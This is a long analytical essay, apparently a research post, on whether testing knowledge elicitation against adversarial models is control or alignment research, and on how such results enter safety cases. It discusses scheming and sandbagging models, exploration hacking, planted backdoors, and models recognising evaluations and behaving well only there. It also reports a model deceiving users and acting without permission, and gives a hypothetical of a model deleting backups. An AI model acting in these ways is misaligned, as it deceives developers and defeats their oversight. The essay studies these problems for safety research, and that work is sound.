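This argument is attractive because alignment is hard to confirm by observation. In AXRP's *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024), a podcast interview, Shlegeris makes the classic point that however well an AI behaves, it may be doing so for strategic reasons. He agrees with the interviewer's suggestion that control deals with matters like whether somebody can break through a wall, while alignment requires thinking about how neural networks generalise and encode desires. Redwood Research likewise argues that control turns questions about a threat into much easier questions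 about what models are able to do.

A small calculation shows what the user of an elicitor would gain. Let p be the probability that the model is adversarial, a the elicitor's accuracy on an honest model, and b its accuracy on an adversarial one. Then

expected accuracy = (1 − p) · a + p · b

| a | b | If p = 0 | If p = 0.5 | If p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 92% | 97% | 94.5% | 92% |
| 97% | 60% | 97% | 78.5% | 60% |

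With the elicitor in the first row, the user can expect an accuracy of at least 92% without estimating how likely the model is to be adversarial. With the elicitor in the second row, the accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 97%, so the user still needs that estimate. In both rows, b has to be the elicitor's accuracy on the worst adversary that the deployed model could be, which may be lower than its accuracy on any model in the test.

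An example that Shlegeris has used elsewhere supports the reply. He imagines asking an AI a question with a numerical answer that would take a person eight hours to work out, and worrying that the AI will occasionally lie on some subject it chooses. He treats this as a control problem, although a solution would look very much like an elicitor. But he doesn't regard getting useful research from a model as a control problem if we assume the model isn't scheming. So for Shlegeris, getting a true answer to a hard question can be control research, but only if the model might be deliberately deceptive.

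The elicitors tested so far do not give their users this independence. Mallen and colleagues' probe learned from questions that the model answered truthfully and had to work on questions that the model answered falsely. Its value for b therefore depends on how the probe generalises, and control was supposed to replace hard questions about generalisation with easier ones about ability. In AuditBench, the auditor's success also depended heavily on how the testers had made the models, though all the models started from the same Llama model. The auditor could not have predicted its success rate from what a model can do.

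The reply therefore describes a goal that elicitation shares with control, but it does not show that a test has reached that goal or even measures progress towards it. A test could do that only if the red team tried to defeat the elicitor with all the ability the deployed model might have, and the tester reported the worst result.

### How much of the argument survives

The argument fails in its general form. A test can start with an adversarial model and train it, so that the conclusion is about a model that no longer misreports. Many adversarial models behave in a fixed way and do nothing to defeat the elicitor. Worst-case testing is also common in fields unrelated to preventing harm from scheming models.

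A narrower version of the argument is sound. The test is a control evaluation if the adversarial model stands in for the model people will use, the elicitor has to work while the adversarial model keeps trying to mislead, and the tester measures the harm that would get through. This is true even though the method under test came from alignment research. Open Philanthropy's wording supports this version, and so does the 2023 proposal, although its authors called it alignment research at the time.

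The remaining tests can still be useful to control. Redwood Research says that many research directions "ostensibly focused on alignment" are highly relevant to control, and considers existing work on scalable oversight at least somewhat applicable. This claim is weaker than the argument's conclusion, but better supported. For example, Mallen and colleagues' probe did well on models that were not trying to hide anything from it. A developer could reasonably choose the probe as a candidate safeguard on that basis, but would then have to test it on a model that was trying to defeat it.

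## The argument that eliciting true beliefs is alignment research

According to the opposing argument, developers who ask a model a question want the answer the model believes is true. Alignment research tries to build systems that do what their developers intend, and training a model to report its beliefs when it would otherwise misreport them brings the model closer to doing so. Starting with an adversarial model makes the training harder without changing its purpose. If these premises are right, testing whether training can make an adversarial model truthful is alignment research.

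The premise about alignment research needs careful wording because definitions of alignment differ. In a 2024 forum thread, Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge with Christiano and Cotra, defined alignment as making sure that AIs do what you want. Rohin Shah, the first author of Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, replied that Xu's definitions seemed to make control a subset of alignment. A model that behaves only because safeguards leave it no choice is also doing what people want. Shah would define alignment as reliably doing what people want in any setting, or as trying to do what they want. Under either of Shah's definitions, a model that tells the truth only while a probe is monitoring it is not aligned.

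Developers want models to answer truthfully, and truthful answers also help them get the other behavior they want. EleutherAI writes on its project page that eliciting latent knowledge seems to capture a core difficulty in alignment, because we can't be sure of recovering what a system knows and we don't. In the vault example, a truthful reporter would have told people about the theft, and they could have disapproved of the action that led to it. Asking a model to be honest can't replace training it to be. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes someone asking a model whether it is now completely honest. A model that always gives the answer its questioner is most likely to believe will say yes.

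A method succeeds if the model answers truthfully afterwards, even if the model started out hostile and misreported all the time rather than occasionally. Open Philanthropy describes earlier work on backdoors as testing whether standard alignment techniques can catch or remove them. Removing a planted habit of misreporting fits the argument well, but catching it is much harder to classify because it leaves the model as it was.

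### Replacing the model after training

Shah gave the clearest statement of the argument in 2025, in a reply to Open Philanthropy's call for proposals that appears in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*. He objected to running control evaluations on scalable oversight methods. A control evaluation replaces the untrusted model with an adversarial one at inference time. Scalable oversight tries to train a model to be trustworthy, so replacing the trained model would leave out the effect of that training. A tester could instead start with adversarial models and see whether scalable oversight fixes them, but Shah calls that "an alignment stress test".

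His comment is about scalable oversight rather than elicitation. But *Oliver Daniels-Koch's Shortform* describes eliciting latent knowledge as an approach to scalable oversight, and AISI classifies label-free training the same way. The objection applies to any elicitation method that works by changing the model.

An invented example shows what replacement would hide. Two training methods start from the same adversarial model, which misreports the answers to 100 hard questions. Both methods teach it to answer 400 easy questions correctly. Method A also makes it truthful on nearly all the hard questions, but after method B it still misreports the answers to most of them. The tester has the answers to the hard questions, but neither training method uses them.

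| Model that the tester examines | False answers to hard questions, method A | False answers to hard questions, method B |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | 4 | 70 |
| A red team's replacement, free to answer as it likes | 100 | 100 |
| A red team's replacement that must match the trained model on the easy questions | 100 | 100 |

Only the first row shows that method A is better. In the other two rows, the tester is measuring the red team's model, which neither method has been applied to.

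The last row is based on a proposal in *Protocol evaluations*, a forum post from early 2024 on how to run a control evaluation when the plan under test includes training. The developers train the actual model and record its training loss. The red team then has to supply an adversarial model with the same loss, and the testers check that loss without training the model. The post describes this as converting training into validation. The evaluation is meant to show how much harm a model could do if it had the same training record as the real one.

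So Shah exaggerates slightly when he says that replacement would completely ignore the training. With a matched loss, the test reflects whatever the training forces a model to do on the training data, but not how the training makes the model behave elsewhere. Elicitation depends on the model's behavior elsewhere, because people want to use it for questions they can't include in the training data with correct answers.

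*Protocol evaluations* gives a separate name, "malign initialization", to a test in which the red team's model goes through the training. It groups this test with control evaluations because both use adversarial models to estimate what would happen if the real model were scheming, but it still distinguishes the two for much the same reason as Shah. People who prefer replacement deliberately give up information about the training because that information can mislead.

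One reason is that a scheming model might notice when the red team has finished with it and start behaving well, making the training look effective. Another is that training can affect a planted fault differently from one that arose by itself. *Protocol evaluations* illustrates this with developers who suspect that their usual training method has produced a malign model. They ask a red team to plant a fault in a model, then try to remove it by erasing everything the model has learned and training it again with the usual method. This removes the planted fault, but if the usual method produced the original malign model, it may well produce another. Limiting computation would rule out this remedy, but a milder one, such as adding a little noise to the model and then training it on the original data, might remove a planted fault for the same reason.

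Shah has similar doubts. Commenting on the experiment with models that sabotaged code when the year was 2024, he points out that those models weren't scheming, and that the effect of training depends heavily on what is going on inside a model. He thinks it is very hard to study the effects of training in a way that carries over to future systems. This weakens the evidence from adversarial initialisation, but even a poor test of an alignment method is still a test of that method rather than a control evaluation.

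### The builder and the breaker

Alignment theorists were reasoning about worst cases before Redwood developed control into a separate research direction, and the 2021 report is organised around such cases. So a hostile or worst-case model isn't necessarily out of place in alignment research, even though nobody intends to build one.

Christiano and colleagues present their search for a truthful reporter as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a situation in which that method might fail, including how the predictor works internally. The builder then explains what a good reporter would do there, and the breaker looks for a bad reporter that the same training could just as easily produce. If the breaker finds one, the builder needs a better method.

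The builder first proposes training on questions that people can answer, and the breaker replies with the human simulator. The builder can then penalise reporters for the computation they use, hoping that reading an answer out of the predictor takes less computation than simulating a person. The breaker counters with a predictor whose internal concepts are so unlike human ones that translating them takes more computation than the simulation. Neither side runs an experiment, and one plausible counterexample is enough to reject a method, even if the method would probably work in practice.

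The breaker is an adversary, but the model it describes need not be adversarial. For example, a human simulator has no goal of deceiving anyone, and the breaker's job is to point out that training might produce one. One commenter in Xu's thread similarly distinguishes staying safe with AIs that are not aligned from making worst-case assumptions about how models represent things or how training shapes them, and admits to having sometimes confused the two. In the same thread, Shah lists a worst-case approach among the characteristics of control work so far, but he doesn't use it to define control.

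The breaker's move also resembles the control evaluation with a matched loss, since both involve looking for a bad model that does as well in training as a good one. The breaker uses this model as an objection to the training method, and the builder responds by changing the method so that it no longer permits such a model. In the control evaluation, the bad model instead stands in for the real one while the testers measure how well the safeguards work.

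An adversarial initialisation is a third way to look for counterexamples. Christiano and colleagues ask whether training could end at a misreporting model. The tester starts training from such a model and checks whether it also ends at one. If it does, the tester has an actual counterexample. If it doesn't, the breaker can still object that training might have ended somewhere worse from another starting point, such as a model in which the red team had planted a more stubborn falsehood, or one that fits the training data better.

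### A probe leaves the model as it was

Many elicitation methods don't train the model. In the earlier example, the model with the probe still misreported 200 answers. Shah's definition of alignment requires good behaviour whatever the surroundings, so by that definition fitting a probe to a model does nothing to align it.

This objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on what the model does in the larger system. The reporter in the vault example also leaves the predictor unchanged, but the predictor doesn't choose the system's actions. If people base their approval on a truthful reporter, the system will choose different actions, so it is reasonable to say that the reporter has helped align the system.

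By contrast, when a model writes and runs code by itself, a probe affects the model's actions only if somebody responds to the readings. That response is control work if the developer blocks the action and alignment work if the developer retrains the model.

In Xu's thread, Greenblatt would include a probe used at run time in a control evaluation, with testers establishing its reliability separately. *Protocol evaluations* lists control evaluations as incompatible with techniques that use a model's internals, which explains part of the difficulty. The model that a red team substitutes may answer exactly as a scheming model would but represent the truth quite differently. In that case, the probe's accuracy on the substitute would be weak evidence of its accuracy on the model in use.

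A defender of the alignment argument could say that checking whether a model is truthful is also part of alignment research. In another discussion, Shah distinguishes work that aims to build an aligned system from work that checks whether a system is aligned, and a probe can help with the checking. But the argument at the start of this section was about training that brings a model closer to what its developers intend, so it doesn't cover checking. To include probes, a defender must add the premise that developers will use the readings to produce or select a better model.

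### Truthful answers and good aims

Training can also make a model completely truthful and still leave it with bad aims. Suppose a company asks a coding model to speed up a database, and the model decides to delete the backups. It will truthfully disclose this if someone asks what will happen to the backups, but if nobody asks, it will just delete them. The elicitation method has worked, but the model still isn't doing what the company intended.

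In a footnote to their definition of misalignment, Shah and colleagues include models that cause harm without trying to hide it, and models whose training has taught them to "honestly believe" that the developer is wrong and some harmful action is good. Either kind could pass a perfect test of truthfulness. The second kind would sincerely say yes if asked whether deleting the backups is a good idea. Questions about consequences would be more useful, because the model and the company can agree on what will happen to the backups even if they disagree about whether it matters.

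A model with no harmful aims can also repeat a common misconception that it represents internally as false. Better elicitation would correct the answer without improving the model's aims.

Truthfulness could keep a model from acting on bad aims as well as reveal them. Shah describes a view that training a model in ordinary human values, including honesty, is enough to prevent scheming that most people would call clearly bad. A model that won't lie would have trouble carrying out a plan that depends on lying. But Shah also says that the human notion of honesty allows white lies. A model with this kind of honesty might refuse to cover up a crime and still tell a researcher that a hopeless experiment looks promising. Someone eliciting the model's beliefs wants its actual opinion of the experiment, which is more than ordinary honesty requires.

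The argument holds despite this objection because it requires only that training a model to be truthful brings it closer to what its developers intend. That makes the work alignment research, even though it doesn't show that the resulting model is aligned. Training a model to follow instructions is likewise alignment research, although a model can follow instructions for bad reasons.

### Rewarding what safeguards draw out

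So far, the two fields have differed over whether the test keeps the trained model or replaces it. Daniels (who appears to be the same person as Daniels-Koch) suggests a way to combine them in a reply to Shah's comment, in *All of Oliver Daniels's Comments + Replies*. He says he was similarly confused, but that Greenblatt at least seems to want control evaluations to cover scalable oversight. Daniels guesses this is because successful control measures should get aligned behaviour out of a scheming model, and developers could then reinforce that behaviour.

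For elicitation, this would work in two stages. The safeguards would first make lying too risky, so the model would answer truthfully to serve its own goals. The developers would then reward those answers until the model gave them by habit. Control research would thus supply training data for alignment research, and a scheming model's own answers would help train it to stop scheming.

Daniels suggests this only in a parenthesis with a question mark, and the suggestion has two gaps. First, the rewarded answers fit the lesson "tell the truth when someone might check" as well as they fit "tell the truth". As with the two reporters, more answers of the same kind wouldn't help developers tell which one the model had learned. Second, some false answers would get past the safeguards. If 50 of the model's 1,000 answers are undetected lies, developers who reward all 1,000 will reward 50 lies of the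 kinds their safeguards miss.

*Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts, reduced scheming behaviour thirtyfold in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. But the models' situational awareness, or understanding of their circumstances, increased during training. The talk adds that frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 show awareness of being evaluated in 54% to 80% of cases, which makes every measurement of alignment harder to interpret.

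To see how large the effect could be, suppose that a model schemes in 15% of tests before training and 0.5% afterwards, a thirtyfold reduction. Suppose also that the original model recognised none of the tests, while the trained model recognises 60% of them and always behaves well in those. All of the trained model's scheming then occurs in the other 40% of tests, at a rate of 0.5%/0.4, or 1.25%. If it behaves in real use as it does in the tests it doesn't recognise, the true reduction is twelvefold, which is still large but less than half the reduction measured in the tests.

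The result doesn't test Daniels's suggestion directly, because the good behaviour came from reasoning about rules and not from safeguards that left the model nothing to gain by scheming. A direct test would need a separate experiment for each stage. The first would check whether the safeguards can get truthful answers from a schemer, and it should use the most determined schemer a red team can supply. The second would check whether rewarding those answers changes the model, so the tester has to keep the model that received the rewards. Alignment and control would share a project, but Shah's distinction between the tests would still hold.

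### Which tests the argument covers

Shah doesn't claim that all elicitation is alignment research. When he sorted research topics in Xu's thread, he put the theory of debate under alignment, disconnecting a model from the internet under control, and "most conceptions of ELK" (eliciting latent knowledge) among the topics that could be either. Greenblatt agreed and thought it more productive to classify the reasons for believing a system is safe, such as that the AI wouldn't do anything bad, or that it couldn't without getting caught.

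The argument clearly covers a test that starts from an adversarial initialisation, applies a training method, and measures how truthful the resulting model is on questions it wasn't trained on. It also covers fine-tuning that unlocks a password-locked model, if the developers keep the unlocked model and don't just want to measure what the original can do. It doesn't cover tests that question a secret-keeping model or read its activations, unless the answers are used in further training.

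Scalable oversight methods that researchers have tried only at inference time are a less certain case. Shah acknowledges that much of the work in the year before his comment was of this kind, but says that the goal, for him and historically for the field, is to use the methods in training. The theory also requires training. In a debate between two models, for example, the hope is that honest arguments win once neither side can do better by changing its strategy, and there is no particular reason to expect models that haven't trained on the game to play it that well. This is a good reason to see the whole programme as alignment research. But an inference-only experiment doesn't show what training would do, so it counts as alignment research because the researchers plan to use the method in training later.

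## What a test result can support in a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers who cite an elicitation test in a safety case have to say which claim it supports, because a good result can be strong evidence that a training method works without being any evidence that safeguards would stop a model from doing harm.

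### Four kinds of safety case

Shah and colleagues list four arguments a developer could make about severe harm from misalignment. Elicitation results could support all four, but each argument would need a different test.

| Safety case | What the developer claims | Elicitation result that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause severe harm even if it tried | The tester's method brings out abilities that test models hold back |
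| Supervision, or control | If the system produced harmful outputs, people would notice and prevent the harm | A monitor detects falsehoods while the model is trying to mislead |
| Incentives | The training process leads the system to pursue the intended goal | The training makes adversarial models truthful |
| Understanding | Analysis of the finished model shows that it produces only safe outputs | A probe reliably reads what the model takes to be true |

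An inability case uses low scores in tests of dangerous abilities as evidence, but a sandbagging model would also get them. If fine-tuning restores the hidden ability of every password-locked model in a test, and the same fine-tuning reveals no dangerous ability in a new model, the new model's low score becomes more believable, whether or not the model is honest. Shah and colleagues also suggest testing for the abilities a model would need to hide its misalignment, such as understanding its own situation. One such test covers many kinds of harm at once. But models will probably acquire these abilities before they can cause any particular harm, so developers can't rely on this argument for long.

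For a control case, the developer has to cover all the system's outputs and allow for the possibility that an AI monitor is itself misaligned. Shah and colleagues point out that supervision during training may use similar methods to monitoring during deployment, but supports a different safety case. For example, an elicitor belongs in an incentives case if it helps people reward truthful answers during training, but in a control case if people use it to catch false answers from the finished model.

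In an incentives case, a developer can show that training rewards the intended behaviour in the situations it includes. The weak point is that it is unclear how to show that these situations cover enough of those that will arise in use.

Shah and colleagues consider an understanding case a long way off. One of their examples shows how a method that reads a model's internals can look better than it is. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights in some layers of a classifier with random numbers. Some kinds of saliency map looked much the same afterwards, so they could not have been showing what those layers had learned. Testers can check a probe similarly, by training it on a copy of the model with random weights. If it does equally well there, it isn't reading the model's knowledge.

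Later in the same paper, Shah and colleagues divide the arguments differently, treating inability and control as the two concrete options and the rest as speculative. They also add an argument from observed behaviour, in which the developer gives the model realistic opportunities to misbehave and sees whether it takes them. An audit for hidden goals fits this argument best, but Shah and colleagues say that nobody can yet reliably measure how misaligned a model is.

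They also warn that some useful safety measures are hard to justify in a safety case because the measures help most when people wouldn't notice a problem. Knowledge elicitation has the same difficulty, because it is most valuable for questions that have no answer key.

### A safety case built on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out an incentives argument in detail in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagine an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research, and want to show that the agent won't sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debates between two AI systems, with rewards that depend on a judge's verdict, hoping to make honesty the best strategy.

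The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game close to optimally.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share of wrong answers stays below a set limit during use, because training continues.
4. The agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. This is stricter than knowledge elicitation, which only requires a model to tell its developers what it believes. Under their definition, a model that sincerely reports a false belief still makes an error.

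The main threat to the first claim is exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying a successful strategy so that training won't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues need a guarantee that the agent isn't missing large rewards in this way, and they don't yet know how to get one. One of their ideas is to study models built to have this fault and test whether some way of forcing exploration overcomes it. This would resemble a test with an adversarial initialisation, except that the starting model avoids successful strategies instead of giving false answers.

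A good result would not support the second claim, which depends on the rules of the debate and on the judges. If the judges share a bias, an agent could play perfectly and learn to give the wrong answers that the judges prefer. Nobody has verified answers to the questions that matter, so Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary procedure that works through every possible argument and counterargument. The developer would have to prove that the debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and then argue that the procedure's answers are mostly true.

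For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error does the most damage it could, as though a highly competent adversary had chosen it. They say this gives the argument a "control" flavour, and in another footnote they call it debatable whether the whole safety case is control, alignment or a combination. The safety case tolerates some misaligned outputs but relies mainly on training. The individual claims are easier to classify, since the first two are about what training does to the agent and the fourth is about what an agent could do with the errors that remain.

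The same average error rate can imply very different chances of harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions while producing a research paper, an average of 1% of them (two per paper) are bad, and it needs at least eight bad actions to sabotage the paper. If the errors are independent, the chance of eight or more is about 0.1%. If the agent instead takes eight bad actions on one paper in four and none on the others, the average is the same, but the chance of sabotage is 25%. Buhl and colleagues require each run to be isolated from the others, so that errors can't add up across runs. Isolation doesn't stop errors from clustering within a run, so the developer also needs evidence about how the agent's errors are distributed.

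Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They call the lack of a guarantee against exploration hacking a major gap, and expect good human judgements to be among the hardest things to obtain.

### Twenty successes out of twenty

The numbers in this example are also invented. Testers build 20 adversarial models and apply the same training method to each. All 20 become truthful. The method has never failed, but its true failure rate may still be well above zero. If it fails on a share f of such models, the probability of 20 successes in a row is (1 − f)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this probability falls to 5%:

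f = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

A failure rate above the bound would have made a result with no failures quite unlikely. The testers would need 59 models without a failure to lower the bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

The bound holds only for models drawn at random from the same population as the 20. Testers seldom have such a sample because they usually build many models from a few recipes. In AuditBench, the recipe made a large difference to the auditor's success. Suppose the 20 models came from only four recipes, and the method works on either all or none of the models from each recipe. The testers would have seen four independent successes, not 20, and the upper bound would be about 53%.

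Now suppose that the 14% bound is correct, that the method fails on 2% of models that were not adversarial, and that there is a 10% chance that the developer's real model was adversarial before the training. Then

expected failure rate = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 14% = 3.2%

The worst-case reading ignores the 10% estimate and assumes that the model was adversarial, which gives 14%. Each figure belongs to a different claim:

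| Claim | Chance that it is false | Does the developer need the 10% estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| After this training, our model is truthful | 3.2% | Yes |
| Even if our model was adversarial before this training, it is truthful now | Up to 14% | No |
| Even if our model still lies, our safeguards will prevent serious harm | The test gives no figure | No |

If the developer's estimate of 10% should have been 50%, the first figure rises to 8%, while the second stays the same. But both are claims about what the training did to the model, so the worst-case reading alone doesn't make the test evidence for control. The third claim assumes that the training failed, so someone has to test the safeguards against a model that is still trying to mislead people.

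If the developer uses a probe that leaves the model unchanged, the 14% could support a control claim, because it would bound how often the probe fails when the model in use is adversarial. The developer would still have to show that catching the false answers prevents the harm.

Even 14% is an average over adversarial models. Suppose the method always fails on one type of model, and one in ten adversarial models is of that type. A random sample of 20 has a 12% chance of including none of them. A red team that searched for difficult models might find one much sooner, but the testers couldn't use its choices to calculate the bound because they wouldn't be a random sample. A developer who wants both an expected failure rate and a credible worst case therefore needs two sets of test models, one sampled at random and one chosen by a red team.

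### From the test models to the real one

Both readings require the test adversaries to be at least as hard to elicit knowledge from as the real model would be if it were adversarial. If the method would actually fail on 40% of the adversarial models that the developer's training might produce, the worst-case figure rises from 14% to 40%, while the expected failure rate rises only from 3.2% to 5.8%. But a much smaller increase in the failure rate on ordinary models, from 2% to 5%, would raise the expected failure rate about as much, from 3.2% to 5.9%. A developer who relies on the expected figure therefore also has to show that the ordinary test models resemble the real model.

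Nobody can directly measure how hard it is to elicit knowledge from the real model, because that would require knowing what the model was hiding. Testers can only make it harder to elicit knowledge from their own test models. Shah and colleagues suggest giving the red team unrealistic advantages, so that the test is tougher than anything the developer expects to face. It is unclear how large those advantages should be, and this approach is also open to the objection that planted behaviour differs from behaviour that arises by itself.

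A system can pass a test because the test is too easy. In image classification, for example, several papers at a 2018 conference used variants of one idea to defend classifiers against altered images, and the defences appeared to work. Within a few months, Athalye and colleagues designed better attacks that completely defeated six of the seven defences based on this idea and partly defeated the other. The classifiers hadn't changed, so the defences had passed the earlier tests because the attacks were weak.

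As in any test on an adversarial model, the testers also need to know the right answers and have evidence that each model knew them before it learned to misreport. If false answers fool the testers into missing half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 20 apparent successes rises to about 28%.

An answer key for the test questions doesn't show how the method will perform on other questions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from those failures. The case shows that a developer can wrongly believe that its tests cover the important cases, although these were not failures of elicitation.

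A bad result is much easier to interpret. Even one failure among the 20 models would refute the claim that the method always works, as long as the testers scored that answer correctly.

### Two mistaken inferences

A method's success on hostile models does not show that the deployed model is aligned. The hostile models are still hostile after a successful probe. Successful training shows that those 20 models became truthful, but not that the deployed model did, and a truthful model may still have aims that its developers did not intend.

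The 20 successes also provide no evidence about the 10%. The testers made the test models adversarial, and could have done so even if the developer's usual training never produced such a model. The developer has to estimate that probability from other evidence, such as an examination of the real model.

A hidden-goal audit can provide some of this evidence. Suppose an audit misses 14% of planted goals and raises a false alarm on 2% of models that have no hidden goal. The developer starts with a 10% probability that the real model has a hidden goal, and the audit finds nothing. The probability of a hidden goal is then

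(0.10 × 0.14) / (0.10 × 0.14 + 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 1.6%

The 14% miss rate comes from the tests on planted goals, but the result also depends on an audit of the real model and on the starting estimate of how likely that model is to have a hidden goal. A starting estimate of 50% falls to 12.5% after the same clean audit. If the real model's goal would be harder to find than the planted ones, and the audit would miss it 40% of the time, a starting estimate of 10% falls to 4.3% instead of 1.6%. In all of these cases, a clean audit should make the developer more confident, but it doesn't prove that the model has no hidden goal.

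A trained model's honesty doesn't prove that the safeguards would hold if the model were dishonest. Suppose a company uses a truthful model for 10,000 tasks, and nothing goes wrong. The company has learned something about the model, but if the model never attempted any harm, the record would look the same whether the safeguards were excellent or useless.

This matters most when people partly rely on the model's own answers to supervise it. Suppose a reviewer asks a coding model what each change does before approving it, and there is a 3.2% chance that the model misreports. In tests with a truthful model that sometimes makes mistakes, the reviewer misses 5% of the harmful changes. If the reviewer would miss 40% when the explanations are false, the chance of both failures is 3.2% × 40%, or about 1.3%. Using the 5% from the tests would give 0.16%, one-eighth as much. That calculation counts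 the model's honesty twice, once in the chance of misreporting and again in the reviewer's measured miss rate.

Developers can avoid this error by running a separate control evaluation, with an adversarial model in place of the truthful one.

### How developers argued in late 2026

Anthropic makes claims of both sorts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out with the model on 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It refers to the company's August risk report for the argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides that argument into numbered claims, several of which match the kinds of safety case that Shah and colleagues describe:

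| Claim in the risk report | Nearest kind of argument |
|---|---|
| 1: Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Inability |
| 3: Unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive is very unlikely | Alignment |
| 5: Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Control |
| 6: Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Control |

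None of the numbered claims is specifically about knowledge elicitation, but the third draws on evidence from deliberately difficult training. One of Anthropic's four lines of support for that claim is its experience with "adversarially-designed training processes". On that basis alone, it considers severe pervasive misalignment somewhat unlikely. Another is its assessment of the models' alignment, which it treats as somewhat stronger evidence. An audit of the released model for hidden goals would belong with that assessment, while an exercise in which auditors look for planted goals would help show how far to trust the assessment. Both would support a claim about the model rather than its safeguards.

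Anthropic considers its safeguards likely to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in some contexts. For misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, it considers them only "somewhat likely" to do so. The overall rating of low risk therefore depends heavily on a claim about alignment, namely that unknown and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.

Anthropic reaches "very unlikely" by combining lines of evidence, each of which it rates as making misalignment unlikely or somewhat unlikely. This is reasonable if one can be wrong without the others being wrong too. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could weaken several lines of evidence at once, and Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that such awareness may be more common than it believes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum critique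 of an earlier system card, raises a similar concern about the evaluators. Most were from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique claims only that some verdicts were stated with more confidence than the methods justified, not that the model was unsafe.

*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes what Anthropic calls its most comprehensive alignment test, an automated audit of the model's behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 had the best score of any model so far. The audit fits the argument from observed behaviour that Shah and colleagues describe. It is good evidence of what the model does in situations like the simulated ones, but it doesn't require finding out what the model believes. Anthropic says it has extended its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios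 based on real incidents, and that the testing still has limits.

At the start of September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk from very low to low, because real incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. The rating appears to have stayed at low since. In November, the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 was still low, although he called the company's judgements about risk categories in general a matter of "vibes".

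OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines under alignment training, containment and monitoring. The guidelines also recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and setting thresholds at which training has to stop. They cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, so a developer whose safety case met them would still have to argue that the finished model is safe to release.

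OpenAI's newer post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), goes further. It explains that the company relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when alignment is less certain. As the model gets wider access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system become more important. This is a sensible way to handle the second mistaken inference, because OpenAI doesn't rely on a model still in training to be honest for the safeguards to work. The company evaluates the model and the safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the next.

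These reviews also partly answer a criticism of the field. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases for AI alignment have departed from practice in other safety-critical industries, where engineers use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. AI researchers have mostly presented theirs as justifications once a system is ready for use. Following the older practice for an elicitation test would mean repeating it whenever further training changes the model, because the earlier result may no longer apply.

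OpenAI has also counted evidence of dishonesty against a model. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report on why the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In alignment tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. Testers can check a model's claims about its actions against a record of what it did, but they have no such record for its opinion of a research idea.

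## What the classification changes in funding and research choices

Researchers have to choose a category for a project long before anyone cites its results in a safety case. The choice hardly matters with some funders, but with others it determines what the red team must be able to do and whether the project qualifies for funding.

### Three headings at one funder

Work with adversarial models could fit under three headings in AISI's agenda for post-training and elicitation. Under consistency training, its term for label-free methods such as ICM, AISI includes a question about adversarial initialisation. Under reward models, it suggests that one team build a faulty reward model and another try to detect the fault. Under preventing research sabotage, it asks for scalable oversight that withstands deliberate subversion, studied with "control-style adversarial analysis". In a separate entry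 under that heading, on retraining models already in use, it asks for "malign initialisations", meaning models that resist the retraining.

The agenda belongs to the Alignment Project, whose two goals cover both control and alignment, so an applicant can propose testing knowledge elicitation on adversarial models whether the work is classified as alignment or control.

The heading still affects what the tester should measure. AISI wants consistency training for jobs such as advising on the design of experiments, where nobody can judge the advice until the experiment is over. For that use, the tester should measure how truthful the model ends up on questions without labels. For the entry on retraining, the tester should measure how many examples it takes to stop the misbehaviour. If retraining needs n caught examples and the monitors catch a share c of the bad actions, the model will take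 about n/c bad actions before the retraining works. With 40 examples and monitors that catch 80%, that is 50 bad actions. If the monitors catch only 10%, it is 400. A developer who plans to retrain the model therefore needs a paper to report the number of examples as well as the model's final truthfulness.

### Requirements that change with the heading

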